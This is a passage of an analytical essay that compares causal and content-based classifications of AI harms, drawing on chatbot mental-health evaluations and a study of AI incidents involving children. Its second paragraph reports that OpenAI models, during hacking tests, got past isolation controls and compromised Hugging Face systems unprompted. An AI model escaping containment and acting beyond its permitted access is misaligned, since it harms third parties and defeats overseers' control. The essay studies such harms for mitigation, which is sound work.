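The target-of-belief role can also apply when a government holds the belief. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expectations about competitors can encourage developers or states to use AI earlier and test it less. For example, a government might wrongly believe that a rival is about to finish a decisive AI weapon and rush its own untested system into service. The rival's weapon is the target of the belief and may not exist. If the untested system then fires on a passenger jet, a coder needs to record both systems, because the belief about the rival's weapon helps to explain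 why the untested one was in use.

An AI system that acts on its own doesn't fit any of the roles well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a real incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal tests of their hacking abilities, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They weren't amplifying a user's plan or helping to write one, and they didn't trigger an illness in anyone.

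Such cases need another role, which could be called "actor." They already fit under AI failure, one of CSET's six mechanisms. But an actor isn't necessarily the only cause. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and its isolation controls failed, so people's decisions were also among the causes.

Structural harms are the hardest to code. Some have a clear date, such as the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Others don't, as in Critch and Russell's fictional story about employers who start using an algorithm that predicts whether a job applicant will be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, some of them steal to get by, and the police arrest them. The algorithm learns from the arrests and rates similar people as even riskier.

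No single rejection in this story causes the harm. If one employer stopped using the algorithm, applicants would still face the other employers using it, so under a but-for test applied to each employer, none would appear to make much difference. The algorithm has also changed the conditions for everyone, so there is no previously healthy person to compare with. A coder could record the first arrest that followed a rejection, but the case might look like an ordinary theft.

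Critch and Russell compare this kind of harm to lead in food. The amount in one meal is too small to notice, but lead consumed over time can damage people's mental health. Regulators can limit the lead in all food without finding the meal that did the damage. Similarly, a regulator could monitor how many employers use the hiring algorithm's predictions and how often those employers reject the same people.

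## Which classification guides mitigation better

The regulator in that story needs to know where to intervene, but doesn't need to find the one rejection that caused the harm. A *control point* is a place in a causal chain where a named actor could have prevented the harm. A label guides mitigation if it helps people narrow down the control point and find a remedy that works there.

A label may not narrow the search enough. The engineer in the all-night romance, for example, still had several features to choose from after the system was labelled an "amplifier". A label can also misdirect the search. If an investigator files a crash under "driver error" when the council could have redesigned the junction cheaply, the label makes that remedy harder to find.

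### Remedies for each role

Each of the four roles suggests some remedies, though the evidence for them is uneven.

| Role | Candidate remedies | Who can apply them | Evidence that they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Safeguards for every user, such as replies that don't confirm delusions and reminders to take a break | Developer | Replies have improved in tests, which don't count illnesses |
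| Amplifier | The same safeguards, questions about chatbot use at appointments, alerts to a relative or friend | Developer, clinician, family | The same tests; alerts to parents failed to arrive in one trial |
| Co-creator | Checks on whole conversations, training to recover after a bad reply | Developer | Some success in experiments and in replays of real conversations |
| Target of belief | Treatment of the illness; removal of claims to be sentient if the system made them | Clinician; developer | Doctors already treat delusions; the design change is only a recommendation |

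The first two rows share most of their remedies because a safeguard against triggering illness has to cover every user, including people with a psychiatric history. Classifying the system as an amplifier mainly adds the option of involving people who already know about the illness and could help.

Alerts are meant to involve those people. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* says parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name one person whom the company may alert to serious self-harm concerns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement.

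In October 2026, however, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that parents received no alerts when its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. OpenAI's systems may treat new accounts differently from established ones, but a parent who has just set up an account will rely on the alerts too.

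For the co-creator role, *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports experiments in which interventions during a conversation depended on how it was developing. It concludes that chatbots do not inevitably amplify delusional language. The result is encouraging, but the experiments measured language, not whether anyone became ill.

Outside psychiatry, Hoffmann's six mechanisms lead more directly to an actor, because most of them specify who or what went wrong.

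| Mechanism | Possible remedy | Who acts | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Ban the use, or set strict conditions for it | Governments, institutions | Some harmful uses, such as weapons, are lawful |
| Misuse | Control the outputs, restrict access | Developer | Blocking phishing emails also blocks some ordinary ones |
| Attack | Avoid relying on a single input for an important decision | Developer, deployer | A defence may stop only one version of an attack |
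| AI failure | Test the system; let people appeal to a human | Developer, deployer | There are few agreed standards for testing |
| Failure of human oversight | Design for human attention spans and reaction times | Manufacturer, deployer | Explaining the AI's output sometimes makes people rely on it more |
| Integration harm | Assess the effects before adopting the system | Deployer, with the people affected | Side effects are hard to foresee |

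These remedies follow from reasoning about the mechanisms, though, and Hoffmann did not test whether they reduce harm.

### Incidents involving children

A study that labels incidents by both harm and cause can show whether one can be inferred from the other. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) labeled both for 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or credibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database.

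The coders gave each incident one primary failure mode, choosing the failure closest to the harm. They also recorded one harm to the individual child and one to the wider population, where the reports allowed it. Jiao and colleagues group the failure modes into four families.

| Failure family | Incidents | Most common failure | Where the failure lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 779 | Use that breaks the norms of the setting, such as what is suitable for a child's age (398) | The product, the institution using it or the rules around it |
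| Misuse | 297 | Malicious use (228) | The point of use, which platforms can control |
| Model behaviour | 196 | Unreliable performance (128) | The model, which developers can change |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | Leaks of private information | Data practices of developers and deployers |

An incident's primary failure does not determine its type of harm, or vice versa. Overreliance or misleading human-like design was the primary failure in 146 incidents, but only 49 of these had a psychological harm code. Those 49 made up just 12% of the 409 incidents with that code.

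Sexualisation and sexual exploitation are a more striking example. They account for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and people might expect nearly all of them to result from malicious use.

| Primary failure | Share of sexual harms | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Use that breaks the norms of the setting | 31% | 30% |
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% |
| Breach of rules or regulations | 17% | 17% |

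Knowing that the harm was sexual therefore barely helps to predict what failed. As Jiao and colleagues point out, misuse controls alone would miss most of these cases. Li and colleagues found a closer link between harm and cause in generative AI incidents, but their definitions partly created that link.

Coding errors could also partly explain why the children's data show no link between the kind of harm and the failure mode. If coders often chose the wrong failure mode at random, the failure modes for every kind of harm would look more alike, even if the real causes differed.

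### Three places to intervene

Jiao and colleagues trace three of the incidents from the report to a possible remedy. The control point is different in each.

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photos of girls at the school into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups. The harm code is sexualisation and the failure mode is malicious use. The girls never used the app, so warnings or limits on their own accounts could not have protected them. The best control point was the app, which could have blocked the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent.

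The second case is the death of Sewell Setzer. Its harm code is loss of life, and its failure mode is overreliance or misleading human-like design. Jiao and colleagues argue that the harm could have occurred without any single reply crossing a safety threshold, so the control point was the design of the interaction. The company could have tested whole sessions, let guardians see how the app was being used, and required the system to escalate signs of self-harm.

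In the third case, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun in 2025, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a loss of rights and freedoms and attributed it to unreliable performance. But the school could have prevented this by having a person check the alert before armed police responded.

The more useful classification differs between these cases. In Spain the content label is enough, because a system should not make sexual images of children regardless of who asks or why. Classifying the case as "malicious use" would more naturally lead to punishing the students or restricting their accounts. In Setzer's case the failure mode is much more useful than "loss of life", which could equally describe a child hit by a self-driving car.

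Neither label helps much in the school case. Many kinds of mistake can take away someone's rights, and "unreliable performance" directs attention to the developer. A better detector might have prevented this arrest, but every detector makes some mistakes, and the school controlled what happened after one. The most useful fact was that there was no human check. Jiao and colleagues mention this as a contributing failure, but they count only primary failures.

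A list of contributing failures would therefore be more useful for choosing remedies than a single causal label, for the same reason that a patient may need more than one of the four roles. But the three cases are only illustrations, so they can't show how often either label would help in the other 1,328.

### How far to trust the failure codes

Two coders independently labelled 150 of the incidents before resolving their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Jiao and colleagues use a convention in which firm conclusions require agreement above 0.80 and tentative ones require at least 0.67, so they treat every finding about failure modes as provisional.

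The difference between 0.73 and 0.67 is small, though it is in the same direction as in Allmendinger and colleagues' study, where AI coders agreed less about where a harm arose than about what kind it was. More important, the coders had particular trouble distinguishing use that breaks the norms of a setting from a breach of rules or regulations. Together these two failure modes account for 625 incidents, or 47% of the total.

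This confusion matters for the remedy. If a company broke an existing rule, a regulator can enforce it. If the company only ignored what people expect of a product for children, someone may need to write a rule first.

The codes also show only association. Jiao and colleagues use the phrase "harm-to-failure pathway" for a harm code and a failure code that occur in the same incident, and they say that this co-occurrence doesn't establish a causal mechanism. The coders did not try to determine whether the harm would have happened without the failure.

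Failure modes also point to actors partly by definition. Jiao and colleagues define some failures as properties of the model and then assign them to developers, who build models. They didn't record which company developed or deployed each system, so their data can't show whether that company was in the best position to act, and in the weapons detector case it probably wasn't.

The large share of deployment failures has a similar weakness. The coders had to choose the failure closest to the harm, which favours deployment because it comes after training. In Rothman and Greenland's example, people call the light switch the cause of the light for the same reason: it acts last. The study shows that many reported harms to children involve more than a faulty model, but not that 59% of them would have been easiest to prevent at deployment.

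### The case for content categories

Even an accurate causal label may come too late for a filter, which has to accept or block a chatbot's reply within seconds. The filter has the text of the reply, but the chatbot's causal role often isn't known yet. To tell whether the chatbot triggered an illness or amplified an existing one, the company would need the user's medical history, and the illness might not have begun by then.

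A company often doesn't need to know the system's causal role to choose a mitigation. In an example published by OpenAI, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model replies that no aircraft or outside force can do that. This reply suits both someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years and a healthy person on a third night without sleep, so a single rule about content covers both cases.

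OpenAI's results from October 2025 are probably the best evidence for this approach. More than 170 clinicians helped the company define three kinds of sensitive conversation and describe good and bad replies to them. OpenAI then trained its model on these descriptions. The table compares the October version of GPT-5 with earlier models.

| Kind of conversation | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in a hard automated test | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use |
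|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 50% to 97% | 42% | about 80% |

The first and last columns use the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as the baseline, so the clinicians' figures aren't directly comparable with them. But the clinicians' figures are more convincing, because the automated test grades the model on the same descriptions that OpenAI used to train it. Depending on the subject, though, the clinicians reached the same verdict on only 71–77% of replies.

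Defining a content category seems to have helped OpenAI improve its model's scores in that category. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for mental health rose from 0.27 to 0.93 after the update and the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.51 to 0.98, while those for harassment, extremism and requests for illegal help changed by less than 0.1. The two categories with large gains also started with the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve.

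Later models did not keep all of these gains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* reports a mental health score of 0.883 for GPT-5.1 Instant, down from 0.944 for the October model, and an emotional reliance score of 0.945, down from 0.986. Another advantage of content categories is that the company can run the same kind of test on every new model and notice when a safeguard has weakened. A test that depended on finding out which users had been healthy beforehand would be much harder to repeat.

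OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on two ChatGPT models, reports results from such a benchmark. The benchmark covers eight categories of disallowed content, including hate, extremism, self-harm and gore, and uses difficult examples based on real conversations. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was significantly worse than its predecessor at avoiding gore and disallowed sexual content. OpenAI uses an extra safeguard outside the model to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users.

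That sequence nearly passes the test for a useful label. The category identifies what to block, and the company can block that output without knowing why the model produced it. The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers overall, but found that it continued to refuse explicit sexual role play.

Automation is important here because people can't read every message. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages in ChatGPT. More than a billion people use the product each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Investigating each user's history would take far longer than reading the messages.

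However, content tests cover only what someone has thought to include. OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench, a set of tests developed with more than 80 mental health experts, partly because most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. Those evaluations could easily miss a patient who has stopped seeing friends but isn't in an emergency.

### When no single message breaks a rule

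In the all-night romance, each of the chatbot's messages might be acceptable. An adult is free to role-play a love story, and the two-hundredth affectionate reply may be no worse than the first. The damage comes from lost sleep and isolation, so a filter that examines one reply at a time would find nothing to block.

A harmful reply that appears late is a different problem. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the opening turn was clean and the first violation came later. A test of only the opening messages would have missed all of them. An ordinary content check on the later replies could still catch the violations, so these cases support checking more messages, but not necessarily using a different kind of label.

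OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes harder tests, which use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests, but it designed and graded them itself, so independent testing would make the result more convincing.

In August 2026, OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol stays safe as a conversation develops, scoring every reply in extended conversations with simulated users. On self-harm, 9.9% of replies were unsafe, up from 3.3% for the previous model. OpenAI had designed the conversations to be difficult, and it saw no such increase when it tried the model with real users. It planned to investigate the discrepancy.

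*DelusionEval*, which replays real conversations of people who had delusions, measured the effect of conversation length more directly. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Only conversations with that much history could be in the longer test, so part of the rise may be due to differences between the conversations tested.

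A second analysis controlled for how often the original chatbot had already behaved the same way. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about 4 points. Conversation length had no clear effect on flattery or on help with harmful acts.

A filter also has difficulty detecting a failure to discourage self-harm, because the fault is something missing from the reply. In the same tests, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave delusional replies about 13% of the time, among the best results. But it discouraged harm in 5.0% of the cases where it should have, compared with 63.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A company that checked only for bad content would have rated the small model as very safe.

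Better training can still reduce co-creation. When GPT-4o continued these histories, 50.3% of its replies met the criteria for delusional behaviour, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Of the replies in the original transcripts, most of which GPT-4o wrote, 86.2% met the criteria, but that isn't a fair baseline because the researchers had deliberately selected harmful passages.

*AI Psychosis* and Mehta and colleagues both conclude that developers should monitor how a conversation changes as well as check individual messages. *AI Psychosis* found that replies that are harmless on their own can add up to a pattern of reinforcement. Mehta and colleagues recommend interrupting a belief as it gradually escalates. This advice targets the process that defines a co-creator, and developers could follow it without knowing the user's psychiatric history.

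OpenAI has started to supply some of the missing history through "safety summaries", short notes that carry important facts from one chat to another for a limited time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). In tests that spanned several chats, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The announcement doesn't give the underlying scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

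In May 2026 the work covered only self-harm and harm to others, so the summaries would probably not have helped in the case of the all-night romance. They also can't include a diagnosis the user has never mentioned. A model with access to every earlier chat might see that someone had become more suspicious since March, but it couldn't tell whether they had been ill ten years earlier.

All of these tests still largely check for harmful content, only in a longer piece of text, so classifying harms by content and classifying them by causal role are less opposed than they seem. But a developer who did not know how such harms build up would have had little reason to add 350 earlier messages to a test. Research into causes can help developers decide what to look for, and automated content checks can then look for it in every conversation.

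Some harms involve no harmful content. In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Hoffmann cites an evaluation that found about 70 dispatches a day in the following six years, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to arrest anyone. Even a correct alert could add to the delay, so a perfect filter for false alarms would not have removed it. The police could have acted at a different control point by estimating the effect on emergency calls before adopting the system.

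### How to compare the two directly

Jiao and colleagues applied both kinds of label to the same incidents, but they didn't ask anyone to choose a remedy using only one kind, and they didn't test whether the remedies worked. A fair comparison would need both steps.

Researchers could begin with 300 incidents that courts or official investigators have examined, because those files contain more detail than news stories. One team would give each incident a content label, and another would give it a causal label without seeing the first team's work. The two schemes' definitions could not overlap, so the definition of the causal label "malicious use" could not mention fraud, for example, and "malicious actors" could not be a content category.

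Both schemes should also have about the same number of labels. A finer label usually narrows the search for a mitigation whatever it describes, so the MIT list's 24 subdomains would have an unfair advantage over four causal roles. Giving each incident several causal labels but only one content label would unfairly favor the causal scheme.

Engineers, clinicians and regulators would then choose up to three remedies for each incident from a fixed list, and say who should carry them out. They would see a short description of the product, such as "companion chatbot", but not the case file. Each participant would also be randomly assigned to receive the content label, the causal label, both or neither. The group with neither label is important because the product description alone may be enough to suggest a remedy. For example, almost anyone would suggest break reminders for a companion chatbot.

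A separate panel would read the full files and list the control points in each incident, without knowing which remedies the others had chosen. If people with both labels chose the right control point no more often than people with only the content label, the causal label would not have helped them choose. Recording confident wrong answers, such as blaming the developer for the handcuffing of the student, would also be useful.

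The panel could judge whether a remedy was sensible but not whether it worked. For chatbots, an easy first check would be to replay real conversations, as in *DelusionEval*, with each set of remedies in place. But replays don't show how users would react, so the researchers would eventually need to measure what happens to people.

To test which classification guides mitigation better, a chatbot company could randomly assign consenting users to remedies chosen from content labels or from causal labels, and compare hospital admissions for psychosis over a year. The trial would have to be very large because serious outcomes are rare. Suppose 7.5 users in every 100,000 were admitted with the first set of remedies and 6.5 with the second. The researchers would need about 11 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

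The largest chatbots have enough users for this, but the company would need permission to link accounts to hospital records. Researchers would also have to follow users who left for another chatbot. Otherwise, a safeguard that annoyed the most vulnerable users into leaving would appear to have protected them.
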